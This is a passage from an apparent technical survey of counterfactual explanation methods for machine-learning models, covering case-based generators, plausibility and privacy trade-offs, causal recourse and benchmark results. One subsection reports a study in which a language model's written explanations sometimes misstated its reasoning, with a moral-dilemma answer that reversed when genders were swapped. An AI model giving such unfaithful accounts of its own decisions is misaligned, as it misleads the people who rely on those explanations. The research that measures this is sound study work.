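p(x₁, …, x_q | F, t) = p(x₁ | F, t) · p(x₂ | F, t, x₁) · … · p(x_q | F, t, x₁, …, x_q₋₁)

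Suppose the query is a refused 40-year-old whose age is fixed but whose number of loans and income can change. MCCE follows the first tree to the leaf for approved people of about that age and copies the number of loans from a random training case there. If that case has one loan, the second tree leads to a leaf for approved people of about 40 with about one loan, and MCCE copies the income from a random case in that leaf. It repeats this to produce K rows, removes any that the model doesn't approve, and keeps the row with the fewest changes, breaking ties by the shortest distance to the query.

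MCCE is case-based because every value is real, but each feature can have a different donor. The query's age stays fixed, while the donors only need to be in the same leaf, which can cover a range of ages. This gives MCCE more donors than exact filtering would, and it is less likely than simple freezing to combine a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

The revised version of the paper provides the clearest evidence that sampling from the target class gives control. Redelmeier and colleagues ran MCCE with and without conditioning on the target class, using 1,000 people from the Adult data whom a neural network had predicted to earn $50,000 or less. About 86% of the rows were valid and unique with the condition, compared with about 25% without it.

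| Rows per query (K) | Queries solved, with class | Features changed | Distance | Queries solved, without class | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 | 3.98 | 1.59 | 633 | 4.66 | 2.19 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.39 | 1.10 | 837 | 4.04 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.70 | 0.56 | 974 | 3.19 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 2.51 | 0.45 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.69 |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 2.39 | 0.41 | 1,000 | 2.45 | 0.55 |

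MCCE needed 50 rows per query to find a counterfactual for every query when it conditioned on the target class, and 5,000 when it did not. The difference in the number of changed features had almost disappeared by 25,000 rows, so much of the benefit of conditioning is that it requires fewer rows. Additional rows kept improving sparsity and proximity long after every query had a counterfactual, but with diminishing returns.

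The results without the condition also show that the formula for independent draws can be far off. If 25% of the rows were valid for every query, ten draws would solve 94% of the queries, but they solved only 63%, probably because the share of valid rows varies between queries. If half the queries had a share of 50% and the other half had none, the average would be 25%, but no number of draws could solve more than half the queries. In the Adult data, age was fixed, and few young people earn over $50,000. A bank that estimates q should therefore do so for different kinds of applicants, not just overall.

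MCCE keeps fixed features unchanged, and its final check ensures that any counterfactual it returns is valid. However, it may not find one, or it may propose a combination of features that no real person has. Redelmeier and colleagues tested how realistic the generated rows are by training a random forest to tell them from real ones. The forest was right 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing, so the generated rows are hard but not impossible to recognise. The order in which MCCE draws the features may also matter, and the researchers simply used the order of the columns.

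Copying each feature separately also reduces the privacy problem of showing real cases. In each of the four datasets, at most 1.1% of MCCE's counterfactuals exactly copied a training case, and an extra step could remove those copies. Redelmeier and colleagues leave open whether someone could still identify a person by combining a counterfactual with other information.

Adversarial random forests model the whole row at once. In *COUNTARFACTUALS*, Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) generate crude artificial data and train a random forest to distinguish it from real data. They then generate better artificial data by drawing each feature separately from the real cases within a leaf, and train a new forest to distinguish that from the real data. They repeat this until the forest can no longer distinguish the two. The features within each leaf are then roughly independent, so a new row can be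 generated by drawing a leaf with the right probability and then drawing each feature separately within it.

To get counterfactuals, the researchers include the model's prediction as an extra feature. They choose a limited number of features to change, favouring those that most affect this particular prediction, and fix the rest at the query's values. The limit for p features is √p + 3, rounded up, which gives 8 for a dataset with 20 features. The forest then draws rows given the fixed values and the target class. Because the forest may not have learned the model perfectly, these rows are more likely to be in the target class but not certain to be, so a final check removes any that the model classifies differently.

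The method takes numeric values from a curve fitted within the leaf, so it is full-space. It can still preserve relationships between features. In one example, a model gave a bad rating to a Taiwanese coffee of the Typica variety grown at 800 metres. One counterfactual changed the country to Colombia, the variety to Caturra and the altitude to about 1,736 metres. Caturra was the most common Colombian variety in the data, and few Colombian coffees were Typica. Another counterfactual raised only the altitude, to about 953 metres.

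Dandl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with up to 20 features, where they knew the true density of every row. On average, its counterfactuals were more plausible than those of NICE's plausibility version and the older multi-objective method, and it was also the fastest. The results suggested that more plausible counterfactuals may be farther from the original row and change more features. A row can be close to one real case and still lie in a low-density region. The forest's density estimates had a median correlation of 0.84 with the true density, compared with 0.69 for the distance to the nearest real case.

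The researchers also suggest training the forest on recorded outcomes instead of predictions. Its counterfactuals would then resemble coffees that the expert jury had rated good, whatever the model predicted. A bank makes the same choice between true and predicted class when it selects donors. The choice matters most to someone who wants to improve the coffee and not just its predicted rating, although neither version shows that higher altitude causes better coffee.

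### When there are several target classes

A counterfactual for a model that recognises handwritten digits can target any of nine other classes, while a loan model has only one. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested five full-space methods on 100 images for every possible target class, using nine neural networks. The images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. They counted how often each method reached a given class within its time limit, and how often it reached at least one of the nine.

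| Method | MNIST: given class | MNIST: at least one | CIFAR-10: given class | CIFAR-10: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 75% | 99% |
| Alibi-CF (based on Wachter's method) | 61% | 77% | 92% | 100% |
| Alibi-Proto-CF (guided by prototypes) | 67% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

A study that accepts any change of class could therefore report that the prototype method always works, even though it misses about a third of the classes a user might ask for. The difficulty also depends on the pair of classes. PIECE, which changes the features of an image that are unusual for the target class, turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Some failures had more to do with the software than with the classes. When Kareem and colleagues excluded attempts that ran out of time, the success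 rates rose to 78% and 17%, and they suspected that errors in the original code caused some of the remaining failures.

None of the five methods copies values from a donor. A method that can fall back on a complete donor, as NICE can, should still find a counterfactual when the target class is hard to reach, but the counterfactual will be farther from the original case.

The target class's effect on plausibility was less clear because the measures disagreed. IM1 compares how well autoencoders trained on different classes reconstruct the image, while another measure calculates the image's similarity to real images of the target class. The correlation between the two was 0.01 on MNIST and −0.07 on CIFAR-10. The prototype method had the best IM1 scores on both datasets, but its images scored worst on a measure of how smoothly neighbouring pixels vary. The same researchers designed the prototype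 method and IM1, so the method's good IM1 scores are weak evidence of plausibility.

### Real neighbours as a test of language models

Real cases can also be used to check an explanation from another source. A language model can explain its answer in words, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

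They turned rows from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient with certain test results has heart disease. For each question they found other real rows that differed in at most two features, the same limit that Keane and Smyth use. To get more matches, they grouped numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50. They also made sure that the neighbours included different recorded outcomes. This gave them 7,000 pairs, and the test for each pair had four steps:

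1. The language model answers the original question and explains its answer.
2. Five other language models see the question and the answer, and predict what the first model will say about the neighbour.
3. They predict again after reading the explanation.
4. The first model answers the question about the neighbour, which shows which predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

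gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and others that newer versions have since replaced, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

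The choice of neighbours determines what such a test measures. Mayne and colleagues point out that changing one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact. If the questions are too different, the observer has to guess what else the model knows. Artificial edits can also create medically inconsistent patients. The conclusions stayed the same when the researchers varied the maximum number of differences.

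For about 6% to 15% of the pairs, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. In the income data, though, a difference in sex, race or age didn't make a misleading explanation more likely, while a difference in education made one about 1.4 times as likely.

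## What real feature values do not guarantee

A case-based method guarantees that each new value in a counterfactual has occurred in some real case, but not that the counterfactual's values have occurred together. It rules out a house with 2.32 bedrooms, but not a 45-square-metre house with five bedrooms.

### Real values in unreal combinations

Suppose the query is a house of 45 square metres with one bedroom, and the donor is a more expensive house of 160 square metres with five. A method that copies only the number of bedrooms produces a 45-square-metre house with five bedrooms. If the query and donor differ in five features, there are 32 ways to combine their values, and only two of these, the query and the donor, are sure to exist.

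The risk is greatest when features are closely related. Suppose floor area and bedrooms follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. If a and b are their distances from average in standard deviations, the density is proportional to exp(−Q/2), where

Q = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9, the small house at (−1, −1) and the large one at (1, 1) both have a Q of about 1.05. The mixture at (−1, 1) has a Q of 20, which makes its density about 13,000 times lower, although neither of its values is unusual. If the features were unrelated, all three houses would have the same density.

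Brughmans and colleagues acknowledged this weakness of NICE's mixtures, and Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, measured how far NICE's results lie from the training cases in the German credit data:

| Version of NICE | Distance to nearest training case | Average distance to nearest five |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neighbour, nothing mixed | 0 | 2.64 |
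| Sparsity | 2.77 | 3.73 |
| Proximity | 2.94 | 3.81 |
| Plausibility | 2.48 | 3.54 |

A real case automatically gets the zero, which lowers its average over the five distances. The other four distances average 3.3, so leaving out the zero removes more than half the gap in the last column. By this measure, the mixtures were only somewhat more unusual than real applicants.

The main reply to the objection is that a new combination of feature values isn't necessarily impossible. In a table with 20 features, almost every new applicant has a new combination of values. However, a distance measured over all 20 can easily miss one impossible pair of values if the other 18 are ordinary. A bank can guard against such pairs by copying related features as a group, as GeCo does, or by showing the whole donor case and accepting that more features will change.

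### A path to the donor

Even a whole real case may be out of the applicant's reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the examples of an insurer that advises a severely disabled applicant to do more sport, and a lender that tells a low-skilled applicant to double their salary. Their method, FACE, looks for a real case that the applicant could approach in small steps, each between two real cases:

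1. Treat each training case as a point in a graph, and connect two cases if they are at most a distance ε apart.
2. Remove connections that break a rule, such as those that change a person's sex or lower their age.
3. Give each connection a weight that rises with its length and with the sparseness of the data around its midpoint.
4. List the cases that the model puts in the target class with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.75, and that lie in a sufficiently dense region.
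5. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, to find the listed case with the lowest total weight from the query.

In the experiments, the weight between cases xᵢ and xⱼ was

wᵢⱼ = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

where p is the estimated density. Suppose one approved applicant is a single step of length 2 away, and the density at the midpoint is 0.01. The weight is 4.61 × 2, or about 9.2. Another approved applicant is two steps away, each of length 1.5 with a midpoint density of 0.3. Each step weighs 1.20 × 1.5, for a total of about 3.6. FACE chooses the second applicant, who is farther away but has more people along the route.

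FACE approximates the cost of each connection from the density at its midpoint. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) explains that the full cost adds up −log p along the entire path, so FACE can miss a gap elsewhere on a long connection. Small and colleagues instead average the density at several points on each line. They also build a graph only between the query and a counterfactual they have already found, whereas FACE connects the whole dataset.

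The whole graph can be very large. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that a common implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the paper's experiments used only a sample of the data. For the 48,842 people in the Adult data, the graph would need room for about 2.4 billion pairs.

The result also depends on the method's settings. On artificial data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual when they connected each case to its two nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.25. Using four neighbours within 0.35 gave a good counterfactual, and using ten within 0.80 gave a bad one. Their only other test turned handwritten zeros into eights, and they left comparisons with real changes over time to future work.

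A dense path is also weaker evidence of feasibility than it looks, because it connects different people at one moment rather than following one person over time. In a table of adults' heights, a dense path leads from 160 to 190 centimetres, but no adult can grow that much. FACE needs a rule to exclude such a path, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call knowledge of such limits essential. A dense path does avoid large leaps into or across regions with few precedents. Records of the same applicants over several years would be better evidence of what people can change.

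### When one change causes another

A counterfactual describes an end state, but a person has to act to reach it. In 2021 Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued that counterfactuals can be poor guides to action because changing one feature can change others.

The bank in the earlier examples approves applicants whose score, 0.05 · income − 0.06 · debt + 0.2 · years in job − 2, is above 0. Its refused applicant earns $32,000, owes $18,000 and has been in the job for one year. Copying the typical donor's income leads to the advice to earn $60,000. But suppose the applicant can earn that much only by changing employers, which resets the years in the job to zero. Alternatively, suppose the applicant gets a smaller raise from the current employer and uses part of it to repay debt:

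| Situation | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice as written | $60,000 | $18,000 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Same income from a new employer | $60,000 | $18,000 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Smaller raise, debt held fixed | $51,000 | $18,000 | 1 | −0.33 |
| Smaller raise, debt falls as a result | $51,000 | $12,300 | 1 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the applicant follows the advice and is still refused. In the last row, a raise of $19,000 is enough, although the applicant would need to earn more than $57,600 if their debt stayed the same.

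To predict such effects, a causal model has an equation for each feature that depends on others. The last row assumes this one, in thousands of dollars:

debt = u − 0.3 · income

Here u stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. The current figures give 18 = u − 9.6, so u is 27.6. Setting the income to 51 then gives a debt of 12.3. A causal method accounts for these consequences when it looks for the easiest set of actions that leads to approval.

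The donor pool may show that people with higher incomes owe less, but not whether a raise would reduce this applicant's debt. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) points out that causal questions require increasingly strong assumptions, many of which can't be tested directly. Most causal methods for this purpose also ignore the time actions take to have an effect.

The objection applies most strongly to counterfactuals used as advice. As an explanation of the decision, "the model would have approved you with an income of $60,000 and everything else the same" is true regardless of how the features affect one another. Simple rules, like those in GeCo, can also enforce known relationships without a complete causal model. Beretta's interactive tool, Feature Space Navigator, instead lets people change the features themselves, using their own knowledge of what they could do.

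### Plausible explanations of a poor model

A counterfactual that looks like the data may hide strange things the model has learned. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits, using three full-space methods to turn a 9 into a 7. Wachter's method produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, and a method by Schut and colleagues produced what looked like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, produced something much more like a 7.

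The network was highly confident that all three were sevens, so validity can't settle which one best explains it. REVISE's image looks best, but the autoencoder has its own knowledge of digits, and the image may owe more to that than to the network. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define two separate goals:

plausible: x′ looks like a draw from p(x | t), the real cases of the target class

faithful: x′ looks like a draw from p_θ(x | t), the target class as the model has learned it

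Sampling from the second distribution starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the model's score for the target class, adding a little noise each time. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from x′ to these samples, and implausibility is the average distance to real cases of the target class.

Their own method, ECCCo, minimises

loss(x′) = classification loss + λ₁ · d(x, x′) + λ₂ · E(x′ | t) + λ₃ · Ω(x′)

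E is the energy, the model's raw score for the target class with the sign reversed. Low energy means the input is typical of the class according to the model. Ω penalises uncertainty. It comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to determine which classes are plausible for an input. The penalty grows with the number of plausible classes.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested the methods on several datasets and types of model. The table gives their results for California house prices with two groups of networks. The ordinary networks learned only to classify, while the joint energy models also learned what the inputs look like. Lower values are better in every column.

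| Method | Ordinary: unfaithfulness | Ordinary: implausibility | Joint energy: unfaithfulness | Joint energy: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Schut | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 1.10 |
| Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were about equally plausible for both groups of networks, so they didn't show which networks had learned the data well. ECCCo's did, because they were much less plausible for the ordinary networks. When a network had learned the data well, REVISE was as faithful as ECCCo, so plausibility and faithfulness don't have to conflict.

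The unfaithfulness measure favours ECCCo because it uses low-energy samples and ECCCo minimises energy. Even so, ECCCo's score for the ordinary networks was only about 9% better than Wachter's. It is also debatable how much such samples reveal about a network that never learned to model its inputs. The measure needs gradients, so it doesn't work for ensembles of decision trees.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested no case-based methods, but their argument applies to such methods too. A whole real case that the model puts in the target class is equally plausible whether the model is good or bad. If a bank's model would also approve applicants aged 140, a search of real cases would never reveal it. That information is of little use to an applicant but useful to an engineer checking the model, who would learn more from a full-space search.

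Instead of making a poor model's explanations look better, developers can improve the model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning. In each round, they choose some training cases, pick a target class at random for each and run a gradient search like Wachter's. The training loss then has four parts:

- the usual penalty for classification errors
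- a penalty for the gap between finished counterfactuals and real cases of the target class
- a penalty for misclassifying unfinished counterfactuals, which serve as adversarial examples
- a penalty that keeps the energies from becoming too large

Developers can also mark features that people can't change, such as age, and the training makes the model less sensitive to them. Implausibility fell by up to 90%, and the size of the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual without altering protected features fell by 19% on average. The models also became more resistant to adversarial examples. If these gains hold up, a free search could give plausible results without donors, and its results would still come from the model itself. But the method requires gradients and control over the training, so it doesn't help a bank that uses tree ensembles or has bought a finished model.

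### What a donor's record gives away

Copying real values can also expose the people they came from. *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) describes an explanation linkage attack, in which someone combines a counterfactual with public information to identify the person whose values it copies.

In Goethals's example, a bank refuses credit to Lisa, a single 21-year-old woman in Brussels who earns $50,000. The bank tells her that she would have got it if she had been three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Lisa can work out that the donor is a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp. If she has a list of the bank's customers with their ages, genders and cities, she can see that only Fiona fits. She then knows that Fiona earns $60,000. She also knows that Fiona is single, because the explanation would have mentioned relationship status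 if Fiona's were different from her own.

The attack works because a combination of ordinary facts can identify a person. Goethals cites an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. Even when a method copies only some of the donor's values, an attacker may be able to guess the rest if the result differs only slightly from the donor.

Goethals and colleagues address this by making each counterfactual k-anonymous, which means that its public features fit at least k people in the training data. In the example, the bank could merge Fiona's age with that of Gina, a 27-year-old woman in Antwerp with an approved application. The explanation then gives an age range of 24 to 27, which also fits a third woman, Ingrid.

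The wider range makes the explanation less precise and may make it wrong. In the example, the model approves someone with Fiona's other details at age 24 or 25 but not at 26 or 27. Goethals and colleagues define pureness as the share of combinations that reach the target class, here 2/4 = 50%. They measure information loss by how much of each public feature's range the explanation covers. Ages in the data run from 23 to 70, so the loss for age is (27 − 24)/(70 − 23) = 6.4%. The loss for gender and city is zero, which makes the average loss 2.1%.

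Their algorithm, CF-K, widens the public features by adding nearby cases of the target class until at least k people fit, then makes small adjustments to improve the result. Goethals compared it with Mondrian, an algorithm that anonymises the entire dataset before anyone takes counterfactuals from it. With k = 10, the results were:

| Dataset | People with unique public features | CF-K: information lost | CF-K: pureness | Mondrian: information lost | Mondrian: pureness |
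|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 16% | 90% |
| Contraceptive choice | 4% | 3.8% | 93% | 7% | 69% |
| German credit | 84% | 21% | 99% | 60% | 91% |
| Heart disease | 5% | 2.8% | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 6% | 3.4% | 91% | 26% | 64% |
| Informs (income) | 76% | 10% | 85% | 36% | 72% |

CF-K lost less information on every dataset because it only has to anonymise the cases it shows. But it took an average of 4 to 32 seconds, which is far too slow for an application like Belgian customs. On the Informs data, about one combination in seven also didn't lead to the desired outcome. On the German credit data, its anonymised cases were still closer to the training data than NICE's mixtures, with an average distance of 1.2 to the nearest case.

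Even with this kind of anonymity, an attacker who can't tell which of the k people is the donor still learns the donor's income if all k have the same income. An attacker may also be able to learn more by combining several explanations. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports less encouraging results than Goethals. Making sets of counterfactuals 2-anonymous greatly reduced their validity in most cases, and one type of attack still often succeeded against DiCE's counterfactuals.

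Besides linkage, another danger is a membership inference attack, in which someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone could be sensitive if the data came from, say, a clinic. Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who cannot access the model and has only a collection of counterfactuals and a small sample of similar data, in *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*. Success here is the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing.

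| Method | Recidivism: exact matches per counterfactual | Recidivism: attack success | Adult: exact matches per counterfactual | Adult: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole real cases | 3.45 | 62% | 1.22 | 51% |
| NICE | 3.02 | 62% | 0.76 | 51% |
| DiCE (gradient) | 0.001 | 60% | 0 | 51% |
| Wachter | 0 | 69% | 0 | 51% |

The recidivism data have only eight features, and many people share the same values, so a counterfactual can match several people. An exact match may therefore reveal less than it seems to, since an attacker can't tell which of three people with identical values is the donor. On the HELOC credit data, which have 23 features, NICE's counterfactuals matched almost no one.

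In the recidivism results, the most successful attack was against Wachter's method, whose counterfactuals matched no training case. This doesn't fit well with Babaei and colleagues' conclusion that more realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. A free search doesn't copy records, but the model's boundary still depends on the training data. Even that attack identified only 2.9% of the training-set members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On HELOC, Adult and a larger income dataset, the attack did little better than guessing against any method.

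All of these studies concern the privacy of people in the database. The applicant's privacy matters too, and *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) addresses how to find the nearest counterfactual for an applicant without revealing the applicant's details to the institution.

### Gaps in the pool

A pool of past successes may contain few people like the applicant. If n donors are spread evenly over d features, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to n^(−1/d). If one group has a tenth as many donors as another, spread over the same region, its nearest donors are about 3.2 times as far away with two features and 1.6 times with five. This matters when a method looks for donors within the applicant's own group, for instance to avoid suggesting a change of sex.

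Past discrimination can add to the distance. Suppose the bank used to approve women only if they earned at least $70,000, but its new model uses the formula above, which ignores sex. A refused woman with $18,000 of debt and one year in the job needs to earn just over $57,600. If the bank uses only women as donors, the lowest income it can copy is $70,000. Its advice is still valid, but it repeats the old rule and sets her target over $12,000 higher than the model requires.

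Requiring a good recorded outcome, as NICE does, can make the gap worse. A bank knows whether someone repaid a loan only if it granted them one, so people it used to refuse can't become donors under this rule, even if the new model would approve them.

The available results cover parts of the problem, but none shows how much harder the advice itself would be for a disadvantaged applicant to follow. When Goethals made counterfactuals 10-anonymous, the minority group's counterfactuals lost more information than the majority's in five of the six datasets, because fewer people shared the minority's public features. Pureness didn't differ between the groups. Small and colleagues observe that a short distance limit in FACE makes its paths more accurate but excludes people in sparse regions, including under-represented groups. Beretta argues that causal methods may make inequality worse if they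 ignore time, and supports this with tests on partly simulated data.

A full-space method avoids the gaps in the pool, but not discrimination that the model has learned. If the new model required a higher income for women, a full-space search would return that higher income. If the problem is only in the pool, the bank can accept donors of either sex and copy only the features that the model uses. It can also reduce the copied income to the lowest value at which the model still approves the loan. That value is no longer guaranteed to come from a real case, but the woman in the example would learn that she needs about $57,600 instead of $70,000.

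## How the methods compare in computational tests

A computational test runs several methods on the same queries and measures the counterfactuals they return. In a fair test, every method has the same data, trained model, limits on which features may change, and access to the model. Researchers who introduce a method usually choose these conditions themselves. Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, noted that the papers introducing the methods they compared had each used only one to four datasets. They ran ten implementations on 22 datasets and found that none was best overall, because performance depended heavily on the dataset, the model and the individual query.

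Equal access can still favour some methods. Brughmans and colleagues gave all ten methods in their benchmark access only to the model's outputs. That suits a bank that uses tree ensembles, but DiCE and the prototype method would have run faster on a neural network with access to its gradients. The available code also affects the comparison. They left out a solver-based method because its code encodes categories in a way that their models couldn't use, and they had to write their own versions of the What-If Tool and of Keane and Smyth's method because neither had public Python code.

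### Failures and distance scales

A method can fail by returning nothing or by returning a row that the model doesn't put in the target class. Brughmans and colleagues count both failures against coverage. Wielopolski and colleagues count any returned row as covered and report validity separately. In their test on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, the prototype method had 95% coverage and 46% validity. Its coverage would be about 44% by Brughmans and colleagues' definition.

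Averaging distance only over the queries a method succeeds on favors methods that fail on difficult queries. Suppose one method explains five easy loan refusals at a distance of 0.2 and fails on five hard ones. Another explains all ten, the easy ones at 0.2 and the hard ones at 0.6. The first has the lower average distance, 0.2 against 0.4, even though the second did equally well on the easy refusals and also explained the hard ones.

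Brughmans and colleagues instead rank the ten methods on each query and give a failure the worst rank, so a method's average rank for sparsity depends partly on its coverage. A method that ranks first on half the queries and tenth on the rest averages 5.5, which is worse than a method that always ranks fifth.

The scale used for each feature can also change which counterfactual is closest. In the earlier loan example, each change is divided by the feature's range, which is $100,000 for income and 40 years for time in the job, so a $16,000 raise adds 0.160 to the distance and three more years in the job add 0.075. But a range depends only on the two most extreme people in the data. If the standard deviations are $25,000 and four years, dividing by them instead gives 0.64 for the raise and 0.75 for the years, so the raise becomes the smaller change.

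Something similar happened with two nearly identical methods in the benchmark. The simplest version of NICE and the What-If Tool both return the nearest real case unchanged, but NICE scales distance by range and the What-If Tool by standard deviation. For the neural network, NICE had the better average rank when the researchers scaled distance by range (5.10 against 5.34), and the What-If Tool did when they scaled it by standard deviation (4.96 against 5.37).

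### Four measures of plausibility

Plausibility is harder to measure than distance. Let R(x′) be the row that an autoencoder reconstructs from the counterfactual x′. Rₜ comes from an autoencoder trained only on the target class, and R₀ from one trained only on the query's class. Four common measures are:

distance to the k nearest cases = (1/k) Σⱼ d(x′, zⱼ)

autoencoder error = ‖x′ − R(x′)‖²

IM1 = ‖x′ − Rₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − R₀(x′)‖² + ε)

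log-density = log p(x′ | t)

Here z₁ to zₖ are the training cases nearest to x′, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for the first three measures, and higher is better for log-density.

The first measure favours methods that return real cases because a training case is its own nearest neighbour. Suppose applicants are typically 0.30 away from each of their nearest neighbours. With k = 5, the score for an unchanged training case is (0 + 4 × 0.30)/5 = 0.24, while the score for a real applicant who isn't in the training data is 0.30. A tester can remove this advantage by leaving the case out of the calculation, or by measuring distances to real cases that weren't given to the method.

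Smyth and Keane call tests for unusual rows "not germane" to case-based methods and use relative distance as a stand-in for plausibility instead. That would make sense if their method returned complete real cases, but it combines values from different cases and can produce implausible combinations, such as a small house with five bedrooms.

Autoencoder error has a different bias. Brughmans and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the plausibility version of NICE, the only method in their benchmark that optimises it. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the error of a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore rows from damaged copies. If the network learns from all classes together, a row typical of refused applicants can have a low error even when the target class is "approved".

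IM1 takes the class into account, but because it is a ratio of two reconstruction errors, it can score an unrealistic row better than a realistic one. A realistic row with errors of 0.2 and 0.3 has an IM1 of about 0.67. A nonsensical row that both networks reconstruct badly, with errors of 8 and 16, has a lower, and therefore better, IM1 of 0.5.

Computing log-density requires a fitted model of the data, such as a normalizing flow. A difference of 1 means one row's density is about 2.7 times the other's. The measure favours any method that optimises the same density model, as PPCEF does in Wielopolski and colleagues' tests. The table shows their results for logistic regression on Blobs, an artificial dataset with three classes.

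| Method | Share that met the density threshold | Local outlier factor (about 1 is normal) | Average log-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 100% | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Case-based method | 27% | 1.02 | −35.52 |
| Wachter | 4% | 2.24 | −9.52 |
| Prototype method | 0% | 2.43 | −9.08 |
| Artelt and Hammer | 0% | 2.11 | −3.51 |

The case-based method comes second by the first two measures and last by the third. A few extreme counterfactuals could explain the difference. If 90 of 100 counterfactuals had a log-density of 2 and the other ten had −370, the average would be about −35. A median would better describe a typical counterfactual, because the average mainly reflects the worst ones.

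Many other measures exist, such as the share of a counterfactual's nearest neighbours that belong to the same class, which is listed in a catalogue from DFKI, a German AI research centre. Some methods require a counterfactual to lie inside the convex hull of real cases, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. *PAR* (2026) argues that this can admit outliers in low-density regions. For example, if the approved applicants form two separate clusters, the hull includes the empty space between them.

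Some unrealistic rows can be detected without a density estimate. Mazzine and Martens point out that many models store a category as several yes/no features, so a search can return a person with both type O and type A blood. The model will still classify that row, perhaps into the target class. Copying all of a category's yes/no features from one real case prevents this error.

### The NICE benchmark

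The 2022 benchmark by Brughmans and colleagues is a useful baseline because it includes both kinds of method. They chose 40 datasets with two classes and at least 500 rows, and trained a neural network and a random forest on each. They then ran every method on 200 randomly chosen test cases per model, for 160,000 attempts in total. The table gives the neural network result first and the random forest result second. Times are averages per explanation, and the plausibility ranks are based on autoencoder error.

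| Method | Coverage (%) | Seconds | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, unaltered neighbour | 100 / 100 | 0.004 / 0.06 | 5.17 / 4.73 | 5.10 / 4.56 | 3.10 / 2.91 |
| NICE, sparsity | 100 / 100 | 0.01 / 0.57 | 1.42 / 1.31 | 1.86 / 1.63 | 4.07 / 4.10 |
| NICE, proximity | 100 / 100 | 0.02 / 0.93 | 1.67 / 1.87 | 1.72 / 1.63 | 4.15 / 4.13 |
| NICE, plausibility | 100 / 100 | 0.08 / 2.1 | 3.33 / 3.15 | 3.48 / 3.16 | 3.27 / 2.88 |
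| What-If Tool | 100 / 100 | 0.006 / 0.10 | 5.33 / 4.87 | 5.34 / 4.88 | 3.11 / 2.93 |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7 / 48.3 | 0.03 / 0.32 | 4.39 / 5.10 | 5.34 / 5.85 | 6.66 / 6.67 |
| SEDC | 78.4 / 72.0 | 0.05 / 1.5 | 3.16 / 3.34 | 4.10 / 4.24 | 5.31 / 5.16 |
| DiCE | 70.1 / 63.3 | 131 / 2,017 | 3.67 / 4.11 | 4.85 / 5.50 | 6.61 / 6.43 |
| Prototype method | 76.7 / 68.2 | 19 / 799 | 5.35 / 5.51 | 4.08 / 4.52 | 5.86 / 5.97 |
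| GeCo | 49.4 / 39.4 | 1.6 / 6.5 | 7.43 / 7.65 | 7.95 / 7.89 | 6.09 / 6.50 |

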